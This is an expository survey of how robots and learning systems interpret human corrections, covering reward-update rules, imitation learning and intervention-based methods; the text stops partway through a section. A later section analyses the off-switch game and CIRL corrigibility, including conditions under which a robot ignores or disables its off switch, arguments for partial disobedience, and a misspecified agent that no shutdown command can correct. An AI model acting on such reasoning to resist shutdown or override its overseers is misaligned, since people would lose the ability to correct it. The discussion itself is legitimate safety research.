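# What a human correction tells a learning system

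## Three ways to read the same correction

Learning from corrections is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning in which a person changes what a system is doing and the system uses that change to do better later. The person might be working beside a robot arm, sitting at the wheel of a self-driving car, or asking a software assistant to redo a paragraph. Corrections appeal to engineers because they take little effort: people don't have to write down everything they want in advance, or do anything while things go well. But a correction is usually brief, and the system could draw several different lessons from it.

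*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table where a person is sitting. Suppose the person thinks the arm is holding the mug too high above the table and pushes the arm down. To the robot, that one push could mean that the person wants cups kept low in general, that something was wrong at that one spot, or that the person expected the arm to move past the table when it was about to descend.

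### Corrections and other kinds of feedback

A correction is an act by which a person changes, or asks to change, what a learner is doing or has just done. It can be a shove or a comment like "no, not like that". An intervention is a narrower case in which the person takes control of the learner while it is acting. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) split a correction into two steps: the person decides that the robot is failing or about to fail, then modifies its behaviour. They point out that most earlier work learned from the modification and ignored the decision to step in.

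The arm's trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through, or plans to pass through, during a task. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, use trajectories to define the main kinds of feedback. A rating gives one trajectory a number (one to ten, in their experiments). A comparison ranks two trajectories. A demonstration is a trajectory that the person supplies as an example of the best behaviour, without reference to anything the robot did. A correction adds a change Δξ to an imperfect trajectory ξ, and the definition requires only that the person prefers the result to the original (ξ + Δξ ≻ ξ).

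That requirement is weak, and it should be, because someone who pushes the mug from sixty centimetres down to thirty has shown only that thirty is better than sixty. A robot that treated the push as a demonstration would go further and conclude that thirty is ideal.

Another way to draw these distinctions is to ask what else the person could have done. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on display. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have shown. In a physical correction, they are all the pushes available at that moment, each of which bends the robot's existing path but leaves its two ends in place. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a small grid with a rug in the middle and a goal on the far side. A demonstration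 that goes round the rug is evidence about both the rug and the goal, since the person could have gone somewhere else, but a correction is evidence only about the rug, because every corrected path would have ended at the goal. By the same logic, a push on the arm halfway across the room is not evidence about whether the table was the right place for the coffee.

### What the robot is estimating

Much of the formal work assumes that the person has a reward function in mind, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it serves what the person wants. The robot has to estimate this rule. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as the mug's height above the table or its tilt, and its weight is how much that aspect counts. Someone who mostly fears spills puts a large weight on keeping the mug upright, while someone who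 dislikes things passing at eye level puts a large one on keeping it low. The robot plans the trajectory that scores best under its current estimate of the weights.

Some learners learn a policy directly, without a reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state (for the arm, a state is roughly its position and velocity). A correction that gives height a new weight in a reward function affects every plan in which height varies, in any room, while a correction to a policy may affect little beyond the states near the one where the robot received it.

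People also push imprecisely, so the robot needs a model of human error. In the usual model, people are noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. They choose better options more often than worse ones, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. Suppose a person's only options are a low path worth 2 points to them and a high path worth 1 point. Under this model, they would choose the low path about 73% of the time, or about 95% if the gap were 3 points. One push is therefore evidence about the weights but not proof, and it is stronger evidence for a reward function under which the push made a large difference.

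### Three readings of the push

In the reward reading, the push is evidence about the person's reward function. Losey and colleagues built their robot this way. It compares its planned path with the path the push implies, raises the weight of any feature that the person's path has more of, and replans the rest of the task. Jeon and colleagues argue more generally that a push should change the robot's estimate of the person's preferences as well as its current motion. The main attraction of this reading is that corrections generalize. If the person pushes the arm closer to one table, the robot will also move closer to a second table that nobody has mentioned.

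The local reading treats the push as information about one error in one situation. *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017) gives a clear example. The force of the push bends an upcoming stretch of the robot's path for a fixed interval, after which the arm rejoins its original path. The method is simple and has no weights to update, but people in the paper's experiments used less force and got better movements than with a conventional compliant controller.

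Other local methods learn from the correction, but only for the states where it was given. In *HG-DAgger* (2018), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues had a human driver take over from a self-driving system whenever it strayed into an unsafe position, steer back to safety, and hand control back. The system recorded the driver's actions only while the driver was in control, then trained on them. This caution makes sense because, as Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) argue in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, a corrected motion may be just an acceptable recovery from a bad position, and the person might never have wanted it if the robot had not been in that position.

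The mental-model reading takes the push as evidence about what the person believes the learner knows or will do. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) state the field's typical assumption that people have all the information they need about the robot's action before they choose their own. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) drop this assumption in *MILE*. Robots do not announce each movement and wait for approval, so a person has to predict what the robot will do when deciding whether to step in. If the prediction is wrong, the push corrects something the robot was never going to do. Under this reading, the robot revises its estimate of what the person expects of it and may have no reason to change its weights.

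It is less obvious how a robot should use such an estimate than how it should use a weight. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) offer one answer in *What Do You Think I Think?*. People taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards, and the learner kept a running estimate of what its teacher thought it knew. When that estimate differed from what it actually knew, the learner told the teacher which part of the rule it was still unsure about. The 30 participants chose more informative cards after these messages than after those of two simpler learners, but the sessions were not measurably shorter. The coffee robot could similarly show the person where it is about to descend.

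The table sets out what separates the readings, assuming that the robot acts on one of them alone.

| | Reward reading | Local reading | Mental-model reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the robot change? | The weights in its reward function | This one motion, or its action at this spot | Its estimate of what the person expects of it |
| What should it do at a second table? | Carry the mug low there too | Carry the mug at the planned height | Keep its plan, and make the plan easier to see |
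| What should it do next time at this table? | Carry the mug low from the start | Start high again, or go low only where the person pushed | Keep its plan, and signal the descent earlier |
| Would the person still have pushed after seeing the robot's full plan? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The second table tests scope, the range of situations that the person means a correction to cover. Speakers can mark scope by saying "always" or "just this once", and they can fix problems in a conversation through what linguists call repair. A push allows neither, so the robot has to guess what the person meant from the force, direction and timing alone.

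The question about the full plan is harder for the robot to answer because it concerns something that did not happen. The robot can't answer it from the force of the push alone. It needs either a model of what the person could foresee or a chance to show them the plan and see whether they stop pushing.

### When more than one reading is true

A push can have more than one cause. The person at the table may like cups kept low in general. They may also have pushed further than usual because a lamp hangs over that corner, and they may have pushed at all only because they could not tell that the arm was about to descend. All three readings would then be partly right about the same two-second push.

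The model Korkmaz and Bıyık propose includes this mixture. In their example, a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is likely to step in because they predict a collision, and less likely to do so if the jar is plastic, because less is at stake. The decision depends on both what the person expects and what they value, so an intervention is evidence about both, and so is its absence. If the person watches and does nothing, the robot's behaviour was presumably good enough, at least given what they expected to happen.

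Wang and Fitzgerald looked for these separate signals in 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a robot arm during pick-and-place tasks. They drew two sets of comparisons from each correction. One set ranked the corrected motion above the motion it replaced. The other ranked earlier moments before the push above later ones, on the hypothesis that the person's opinion of the robot was falling until they stepped in. Models trained on the corrected motion did well at inferring the goal of the task, and models trained on the moments before the push did better at predicting when it would come. Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that how people correct and when they correct carry complementary information. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than their results support, since the combined model did not significantly beat the model trained on the moments before the push on either task. But those moments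 clearly do hold information, which a learner that uses only the push would miss.

### What goes wrong with the wrong reading

A robot can learn more from a correction than the person intended. It may apply the correction too broadly, carrying every cup low in every room when the person was only fixing one awkward moment. Pushes are also imprecise. Losey and colleagues note that a push meant to lower the mug may also tilt it, and a robot that treats every aspect of the push as deliberate will infer that the person wants the mug tilted. They call this unintended learning.

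The problem does not need a clumsy person, either. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these could be the reason for the drag. In one of their tests a cup stood beside the laptop and only the laptop mattered. None of the four models they compared could work that out from movements of the robot. When they instead held the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop, one of the four learned something close to the right preference. (They supplied these corrections themselves, so it remains open whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop.)

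Worse, the robot's list of explanations may not include the right one. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who wants cups kept close to the table and a robot with no feature for distance to the table. This is called misspecification, which means that none of the hypotheses available to the learner matches what the person wants. If the robot must still choose one, it will attribute the push to whichever feature happens to fit.

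Learning too little is a more visible failure. Many robots treat a push as a disturbance. They yield to it safely, then return to the original plan when the person lets go. Losey and colleagues observe that people then have to push repeatedly to get the behaviour they want. This is tiresome, but the person can at least see that the robot has not learned anything, whereas a wrong weight may go unnoticed until the robot reaches the second table.

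A correction can also come from a misunderstanding. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) provides direct evidence of this. Participants cleared a table with a robot that could handle every object on it, but they were afraid it would drop the wine glass and often stopped it from taking the glass. When the robot started with plastic bottles and left the glass until last, interventions on the glass fell by 31% among 201 online participants and by 71% among 20 people working with a real robot, compared with when it started with the glass.

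What makes this useful is that the researchers had fixed the payoffs. A glass that the robot cleared safely earned 3 points, more than any other object, a broken one cost 9, and a glass that the person took over earned nothing. So the two groups had the same stated reasons to want the robot to succeed, and what differed was how much evidence of its ability they had seen. A robot that applied the reward reading to those interventions would have learned to leave wine glasses alone, which is the opposite of what paid best. (The participants could see which object the robot was reaching for. They misjudged its skill and not its plan, so showing them the plan would not have helped much.)

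A missing correction can mislead in the same way. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports that people were more likely to miss necessary corrections when they supervised an incompetent robot. The problem also extends beyond robot arms. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats a human evaluator's feedback on an AI system as depending on what the evaluator believes the system did. A learner with an exact model of how the evaluator forms those beliefs can infer what the evaluator values, up to some remaining ambiguity, but a robot that has only one push to learn from has no such model.

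## Formal models: corrections as evidence about what the person wants

To learn anything general from a push, a robot needs a rule that turns a force on its arm into a new estimate of what the person values. Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan developed one in two conference papers in 2017 and 2018, and Losey and colleagues give the full derivation in the journal version. Much later work builds on this rule or drops one of its assumptions.

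### From a push to new weights

The derivation starts from a reward function made of weighted features, minus a cost for the person's own effort. The person knows the weights, written θ, and the robot doesn't. So θ is a hidden part of the state of the world, and the person's pushes are the robot's observations of it. (The formal name for such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.)

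An observation is only useful if the robot has some idea how likely it would be under each possible θ. Here the person is noisily rational:

P(push | state, robot's action; θ) ∝ exp(Q(state, robot's action + push; θ))

Q is the total reward that would follow if the arm made the combined movement now and acted perfectly for the rest of the task. A robot that treats pushes as accidental bumps is in effect using a flat distribution instead. All pushes are then equally likely whatever θ is, so the robot can't learn anything from them.

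Bayes' rule would in principle let the robot infer θ from the corrections, but an arm with seven joints can't finish the calculation while someone is pushing it, so Losey and colleagues make some approximations. The robot plans as though its uncertainty about θ will disappear at the next moment. This separates learning from acting, but it also means the robot never acts in order to find out more. The robot keeps one best estimate of θ instead of a spread of possibilities. It also plans a whole trajectory instead of a policy, then follows it with a controller that gives way under force.

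Working with paths means that the robot has to turn a push into a path. It does this by spreading the push along the path it had planned:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

Here ξ_r is the planned path and ξ_h is the path the person supposedly intended. U_h holds the person's force at the moment of the push and zeros elsewhere, μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix A sets how a bend at one point affects its neighbours. The A used in the experiments links each point to the ones before and after, so the path bends smoothly instead of spiking at one point, and its two ends stay put. Losey and O'Malley used the same bending in 2017 as a complete response to a push, but here the bent path is only evidence about θ. It is partly the robot's guess, since the person supplied one force and the robot computed the rest of the change.

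The robot then assumes that people tend to intend paths that score well and stay close to the planned one. To get a proper probability it would have to add up the scores of every path the person might have intended. Losey and colleagues approximate that sum by expanding around the planned path, which leaves

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ exp(R(ξ_h; θ) − R(ξ_r; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

where R is the total reward along a path and λ sets the cost of effort. All the other pushes the person could have made have dropped out, and the robot compares the intended path only with its own plan. Two more assumptions finish the job: that pushes are independent of each other once θ is fixed, and that the robot's prior is a bell curve around its starting weights, with variance α. Setting a derivative to zero gives the update rule:

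new weights = old weights + α × (features of intended path − features of planned path)

The robot replans with the new weights and repeats this for as long as the person pushes. It replans from the start of the path, not from wherever the person has just moved it, because otherwise the arm would stop resisting and the person couldn't feel where the robot planned to go.

The approximations seem to reduce performance only slightly, at least in a toy problem. In a flat simulated world where θ could take only two values, Losey and colleagues compared the fast rule with a fuller calculation that kept a proper belief over θ. When the simulated person behaved according to the model, the normalized regret (the reward lost relative to ideal behaviour) was 0.62 for the fast rule and 0.55 for the fuller one. But both robots planned as if θ were about to become known, so the simulation doesn't measure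 the effect of that first approximation.

### Updating every feature or only one

Suppose a person pushes the coffee mug down. The intended path scores 0.4 higher than the planned one on closeness to the table and, because the person's wrist also turned a little, 0.1 higher on tilt. The step size α is 0.5.

| | Closeness to the table | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between intended and planned path | +0.4 | +0.1 |
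| Change in weight if the robot updates every feature | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Change in weight if it updates only the most changed feature | +0.20 | 0 |

Small errors like this 0.05 add up if they always go in the same direction. After four such pushes, a robot that updates every weight has added 0.80 for closeness and 0.20 for tilt. It now gives tilting the mug a quarter as much weight as lowering it, and the person needs more pushes to undo that.

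The one-feature rule comes from assuming that the person is trying to change only one feature at a time, though they can move on to another the next moment. Suppose the person wants only the weight on closeness to change. The ideal push would then shift the path's features in the same direction as replanning with a slightly higher weight would. The robot can work out this direction for each weight, find the direction that best matches the push it felt, and update only the corresponding weight.

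Those directions are too slow to compute during a push, so Losey and colleagues simplify again by assuming that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The best match is then the feature that changed most, provided the features are on comparable scales.

The shortcut ignores how the arm's mechanics link closeness and tilt. Suppose the wrist always tips as the arm comes down, so that any gain in closeness brings a quarter as much tilt. Someone who cared only about closeness would then produce exactly +0.4 in closeness and +0.1 in tilt. The full calculation would attribute this push entirely to closeness. The shortcut gives the same answer here, but only because 0.4 is bigger than 0.1. On an arm where lowering the mug changed tilt more than closeness, the shortcut would select the wrong feature.

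In simulation, the two rules did equally well when the person pushed accurately. When the simulated person tended to pull the mug towards their own body by mistake, they had to correct the robot at 5.24 timesteps on average under the all-features rule and 3.56 under the one-feature rule. A weakness of the one-feature rule is that when a push is meant to correct two things, the robot ignores one of them until the person pushes again. With real users, the one-feature rule had mixed results when only one weight was wrong at the start.

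Neither rule has solved the problem. Ngui and colleagues list later attempts, including StROL, a 2024 method that still learns online from pushes but modifies the learning process so that noisy feedback does less damage.

### What else the person could have done

Jeon and colleagues put the update rule inside their account of feedback as a choice from a set of options. To compare the options, the robot needs what they call a grounding function, which turns each one into a trajectory. (A push has no reward of its own, and neither does a sentence, so the robot has to score the behaviour that each would lead to.) For a push, the grounding is the same smooth bending of the path. The probability that a person picks option c from the set C is then

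P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where ψ is the grounding function, r is the reward function, β measures how reliably the person picks good options, and the sum runs over every c′ in C.

The denominator makes the meaning of a push depend on the pushes the person didn't make. Say the mug is travelling 60 cm above the table and the person pushes it down to 30. One hypothesis is that lower is always better, so heights of 60, 45, 30 and 15 cm are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points. Another is that 30 cm is ideal, so the same heights are worth 0, 1, 2 and 1. With β set to 1, the chance of a push to exactly 30 cm under each hypothesis is as follows:

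| Heights the person could have chosen | If lower is always better | If 30 cm is ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or 30 | 88% | 88% |
| 60, 45 or 30 | 67% | 67% |
| 60, 45, 30 or 15 | 24% | 53% |

Stopping at 30 cm is informative only if the person could have gone on to 15. A robot that began undecided between the two hypotheses would then be about 69% confident that 30 cm is ideal. But if the arm of the person's chair blocked the way to 15, the push fits both hypotheses equally well, and the robot became more confident only because it assumed an option that didn't exist. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the robot never observes an implicit set of options, and that a wrong guess about it can make the inference worse.

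Jeon and colleagues treat an off switch in the same way, as a choice between two options. If the person does nothing, the robot carries out its plan, and if they press the switch, it stays where it is for the rest of the task. Someone who can push, speak or press the switch is also choosing between these kinds of feedback, which Jeon and colleagues call the meta-choice. A person who presses the switch when a push would have been just as easy has presumably decided that no small adjustment would help, and a robot that considers only the switch press would miss that.

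### When the corrected path is only better

It is possible to assume much less. In coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims developed and Jain and colleagues applied to robot arms, the person only has to return something better than what the robot offered. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, write the assumption as

θ · Φ(ξ_h) > θ · Φ(ξ_r)

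where Φ adds up the features along a path. They then take one small step towards weights that widen the gap between the two sides. The result is the same update rule as before, which in this literature goes by the name of the Preference Perceptron. So a designer who doubts that people are noisily rational can keep the rule and drop that justification for it.

But the weak assumption supports much less than the rule infers. For the mug, it requires only that 0.4 times the weight on closeness plus 0.1 times the weight on tilt is greater than zero. Someone who likes closeness and dislikes tilt three times as strongly meets this requirement (0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1). So does someone who doesn't care about closeness and just wants the mug tilted. The push rules out half of the possible weights, and the update rule picks one direction from the rest. That direction is a reasonable guess, which later pushes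 can correct.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, keep the idea that a correction is a deliberate improvement but drop the list of features. Their reward function is a neural network that scores states directly, so nobody has to tell a factory robot in advance that the angle of a chair leg might matter. The robot makes many slightly altered copies of the person's correction or full demonstration, then trains the network to score the person's version above the copies. It can also learn from rankings.

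This assumes more than coactive learning does, because the person's path must now be better than nearby paths as well as the path it replaced. Some of those nearby paths will be the same low path with the mug held straighter. If the person tilted the mug by accident, training on that comparison teaches the network that the tilt was an improvement. More pushes would probably correct this. The set of options still matters as much as it does for Jeon and colleagues, but here the robot generates it.

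The comparison has lasted best. Metz and colleagues still define a correction by it, and the learners that Ngui and colleagues tested in 2026 train on a version of the two-option noisily rational model. Hand-written lists of features have lasted less well, because people keep correcting things that aren't on them.

### Pushes that belong together

The update rule adds up pushes one at a time, as if they were independent. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk et al., 2021) gives an example where this goes wrong. Two robot arms are carrying a bag of groceries, and the person can only push one arm at a time. The person pushes one arm away from an obstacle, which also brings it closer to the other arm, and plans to correct the second arm next. A robot that considers only the first push will conclude that the person wants the bag squeezed.

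Learning only from the final path, after the person has finished, doesn't solve this. The robot would learn nothing during the task, when the person most needs it to. And because the person was alternating between the two arms, the robot may keep the right distance from the obstacle in some stretches of the final path and hold the bag properly in others, but not do both throughout.

Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence so far. For K corrections, the score is

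Σ α^(K−t) R(ξ_t; θ) − γ Σ ‖a_t‖²

where ξ_t is the path after correction t, a_t is the force the person applied, and both sums run from the first correction to the last. (This α is a discount on earlier paths and has nothing to do with the step size.) The first part rewards good paths along the way as well as at the end, on the grounds that people won't crush the groceries just to finish sooner. The second part counts effort. If some θ would make half of the person's pushes pointless, that θ is probably wrong.

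To turn the score into a probability, the robot compares it with the best score that any sequence of K corrections could have achieved under the same θ. Finding that best score is slow because it means choosing both when to push and how hard. Li and colleagues do this in advance by sampling possible times at random, optimizing the forces for each, and storing the results for a range of values of θ. During the task, the robot only has to look them up.

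Their robots learned better from sequences than from separate pushes or from the final path, in both an online navigation task and an in-person task with robot arms. The formula suggests that this gain should start with the second push, because after a single push there is no sequence to reason about and the model is almost the same as the independent one. The robot may therefore still briefly infer that it should squeeze the bag, and only the second push can correct that.

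### Keeping track of what the robot doesn't know

Under the basic update rule, the hundredth push moves the weights as far as the first. The step size α, which was originally the variance of the robot's prior, doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates. The robot keeps a single estimate of the weights and doesn't track how well supported it is.

Losey and O'Malley show why uncertainty matters with a robot carrying coffee past a laptop that stands near a table. The person pushes the arm away from the laptop, which also moves it away from the table. If the robot keeps only a single estimate of what the person wants, it will avoid both from then on. If it also tracked its uncertainty, it could be confident about the laptop and unsure about the table.

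They get this by replacing the step size with the gain of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The gain is large when the robot's weights are uncertain and small when corrections are noisy. In the simplest case, with one weight, a starting variance of 1 and correction noise of 1, the gain is 0.5 for the first push, 0.33 for the second and 0.25 for the third. If each intended path is 0.4 closer to the table than the plan, the weight rises by 0.20, then 0.13, then 0.10, where the fixed rule would add 0.20 every time. The filter also allows for preferences that drift, which stops the gain from falling to zero.

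A robot that tracks its uncertainty can put itself in situations where corrections will be informative. Losey and O'Malley have it choose the starting position, or virtual scene, that will reduce its uncertainty most, which it can calculate before the person has pushed it. If it has already learned the person's preference about the laptop, for instance, it starts nearer the table. Once the person has stopped correcting it, the robot can plan cautiously by considering weights one standard deviation either side of its estimate and planning for the worst of them.

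In simulations across 48 environments, the robots that tracked uncertainty learned faster than the one that didn't. The simulated people fixed only the worst point on the path, which doesn't match the filter's model of human behavior, so the result doesn't depend on a perfect match. A theoretical drawback is that the filter assumes each person is trying to show the robot the best path and missing by some random amount. This is close to treating a correction as a noisy demonstration, which coactive learning avoids.

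### Should a confident robot give way?

A robot whose gain has shrunk will barely change its weights when someone pushes it. That is the right response if its estimate is good and the push was careless, but it is alarming if the estimate is wrong and the person is trying to stop it. The off switch is the simplest case of this problem, and most of the theory is about it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options. It can act immediately, bypassing the person; propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth zero. The person knows what the action is worth to them. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it has only a belief about the action's value.

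Suppose the robot thinks the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 on average. Waiting for a person who never makes mistakes is worth 8, because they will veto the action in exactly the bad cases. If the person makes the wrong call 10% of the time, waiting is worth 7. At 30% it is worth only 5, and the robot does better by ignoring the switch. When the stakes are equal, as they are here, waiting is better if the person's error rate is lower than the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99% sure will wait only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

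Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more general versions of this. With a perfectly rational person, a robot never loses by waiting, however confident it is. If the robot is completely certain of what the person wants, waiting is best only when the person is perfectly rational. If the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve, its incentive to wait is the difference between two quantities. The first grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the action's real value. The second, which is subtracted, is the loss the robot would expect if the person's vetoes were random. Their example of a robot that is right not to defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

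Making the robot permanently unsure about what the person wants would lead it to defer more, but would also make it less useful. In the simulations in "The Off-Switch Game", the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. The paper also notes that the game is limited in that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, get the information it needed from them, and then decide.

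Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extend the argument to a series of orders and favour some disobedience. A robot that infers the person's preferences and acts on its average estimate can expect to do at least as well as one that follows every order, and strictly better if the person sometimes errs. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. These results assume that the robot's model of the person is right.

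Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, challenges that assumption. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general setting in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth either +2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In one case out of ten, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth either +2 or +54. The robot is still uncertain about the reward, as the theory says it should be, but the risky action now looks better to it whichever value is true. No instruction can therefore change its choice, and adding a shutdown command doesn't help. The loss of 50 occurs 5% of the time, which is enough to make the person's reward negative on average.

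Carey's objection defeats the stronger claim that uncertainty by itself makes a robot correctable. The robot has to be uncertain about the particular thing it has got wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this easier to see by restating the game so that Nature first draws the action's value from a probability distribution. The robot reasons from its own version of that distribution, so errors in that version can make its conclusions wrong.

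Milli and colleagues had anticipated part of this, and they recommend erring on the side of obedience. A robot that estimates weights from the person's orders alone, with no prior, will follow a first order whenever some possible set of weights would make that order the best one. If the robot finds during a trial period that it would often have disobeyed first orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey from then on. Carey answers that this check catches only some kinds of error, and that the robot remains uncorrectable when it has the other kinds.

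Later work has mostly spelled out the assumptions behind the original result. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will shut down when it should if certain conditions hold. Two of the conditions are that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. A robot arm often won't know what the human has observed, and a toddler can't be relied on to ask for a shutdown only when one is needed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends earlier results on shutdown resistance to agents that maximize expected reward while unsure what state the world is in. Its setting includes catastrophes that the agent's reward function wrongly scores as good.

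Carey prefers shutdown to depend on something smaller than a correct model of human values, such as one verified module that always obeys the command. In Carey's game, this makes the expected result positive again, at 0.9, but the benefit disappears if the robot can find a route that avoids the button.

The coffee robot already has a limited version of such a module. Its controller yields to a push whatever its weights are, so a person can move the mug down even when the robot has high confidence that it belongs up high. That confidence only affects what the robot does after the person lets go.

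## Formal models: corrections as local fixes, and corrections the learner cannot explain

A robot can learn from a push without estimating what the person values. It can store what the person did at that spot and do the same when it next gets there. In imitation learning, the system learns a policy this way, by copying examples of behaviour, including corrections.

### The person's action as a label

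Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy on state-action pairs from an expert's demonstrations. Experts rarely make mistakes, so the policy sees few examples of how to recover from them. A small error can take it to an unfamiliar state, where it makes a bigger one. In the worst case, the total loss from these errors grows with the square of the task's length. Ignoring constants, a policy that errs 1% of the time over 100 steps could have a total loss as high as 100 (0.01 × 100²), compared with 1 if its errors didn't compound.

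Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed the standard remedy, now called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert supplies the action they would have taken in each state it reached, and the learner retrains on all the answers so far. Each answer is a label that gives the right action for one state. With this method, the worst-case loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

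People find this kind of labelling hard. In some versions of DAgger, a driver's steering has no effect on the car, so the driver gets no feedback. In others, a weighted coin toss decides at every moment whether the driver or the car is in control, which can make the wheel feel slow to respond. HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues' self-driving method, avoids both problems by letting the driver take over completely. In a simulation where the car had to weave between parked cars, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds.

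But HG-DAgger still treats whatever the driver does as correct. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy trained to copy that action would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it would do better to learn not to get so close.

### Stepping in as a penalty

RLIF learns from when a person intervenes, without treating the corrective action as a label to copy. The step before each intervention gets a reward of −1, every other step gets 0, and the system uses reinforcement learning to avoid the penalty. The corrective action therefore doesn't have to be good. Luo and colleagues assume only that people are more likely to step in when the robot is doing badly. They reason that noticing a mistake is often easier than fixing it well.

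Reinforcement learning also lowers the value of earlier states that lead to a penalty. If future rewards lose 10% of their value per step, a state that always leads to a penalty of −1 five steps later is worth about −0.59, and one that leads to it twenty steps later is worth about −0.12. The car can therefore learn to slow down well before the driver would have braked.

The simulated experts in these experiments had two parts: a policy for acting, which could be very poor, and a separate value function for judging the robot. They usually stepped in when they judged their own action to be better than the robot's by some margin. In a walking task, an expert that scored about 20 (where 100 is the reference expert's score) taught RLIF to score 103 and HG-DAgger to score 12. When the interventions came at random times, RLIF scored only 19. The theory points the same way. Luo and colleagues prove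 an upper bound on how far RLIF falls short of the best policy:

shortfall ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

V* is the best achievable value, V_ref is the value of the policy the expert judges by, V_exp is the value of the policy the expert acts by, and γ is the discount factor. The bound's last term grows with the expert's tolerance for mistakes (δ) and with how often the learner departs from those policies (ε). The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only V_exp, so an expert who judges well but acts badly can help RLIF but not DAgger.

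RLIF also worked on a real robot arm with a human operator. It learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in about 20 minutes, and then succeeded every time.

RLIF relies on people's judgement instead of their skill, and their judgement can be wrong too. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the people who stopped a robot from clearing the wine glass would have taught RLIF to leave glasses alone. Since only interventions carry a penalty, a mistake that nobody notices counts as good behaviour.

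### Why a local fix spreads

A label literally applies to one state, but a robot arm almost never returns to exactly that state, so a policy that applied the label only there would be useless. A trained policy treats similar states alike. Which states count as similar depends on how the learner represents the world, and the person giving the correction usually has no control over that.

Suppose a coffee robot spreads each correction to nearby states with strength exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two states in its representation and ℓ is 20 cm. A person lowers the mug by 10 cm beside a guest. The robot will now lower the mug by 6.1 cm at a point 20 cm further along, but by only 0.1 cm at 60 cm. If the robot moves to a room with no guests and represents only the arm's position relative to the table, the corresponding spot is at distance zero, so it will lower the mug by the full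 10 cm. If it works from raw camera images instead, a new tablecloth could make the original table look so different that the same correction disappears there.

Neural networks don't have an explicit ℓ, but training gives them a similar tendency. HG-DAgger shows how much the inputs matter. The driver sees the whole road, while the policy receives only seven numbers: the car's position, heading and speed, its distances to the two edges of the lane, and its distance to the next parked car in each lane. If the driver swerved to avoid a dog, the car would learn to swerve whenever those seven numbers were similar.

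Kelly and colleagues can estimate which situations the labels don't cover. They train several networks and measure how much their outputs disagree, which they call doubt, then set a threshold from the doubt recorded when drivers took over. High doubt suggests that the car is somewhere unfamiliar. This measure wouldn't help with the dog, though, because the seven numbers would look familiar.

### Keeping a correction in its place

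Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, limit the spread on purpose. Their method, Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), leaves the robot's existing policy alone and adds a small adjustment, called a residual, at moments when a person would probably have been about to correct it:

action = original action + gate × adjustment

The gate is either 0 or 1. When it is 0, the robot does exactly what it did before, so a bad adjustment can't spoil parts of the task that already worked.

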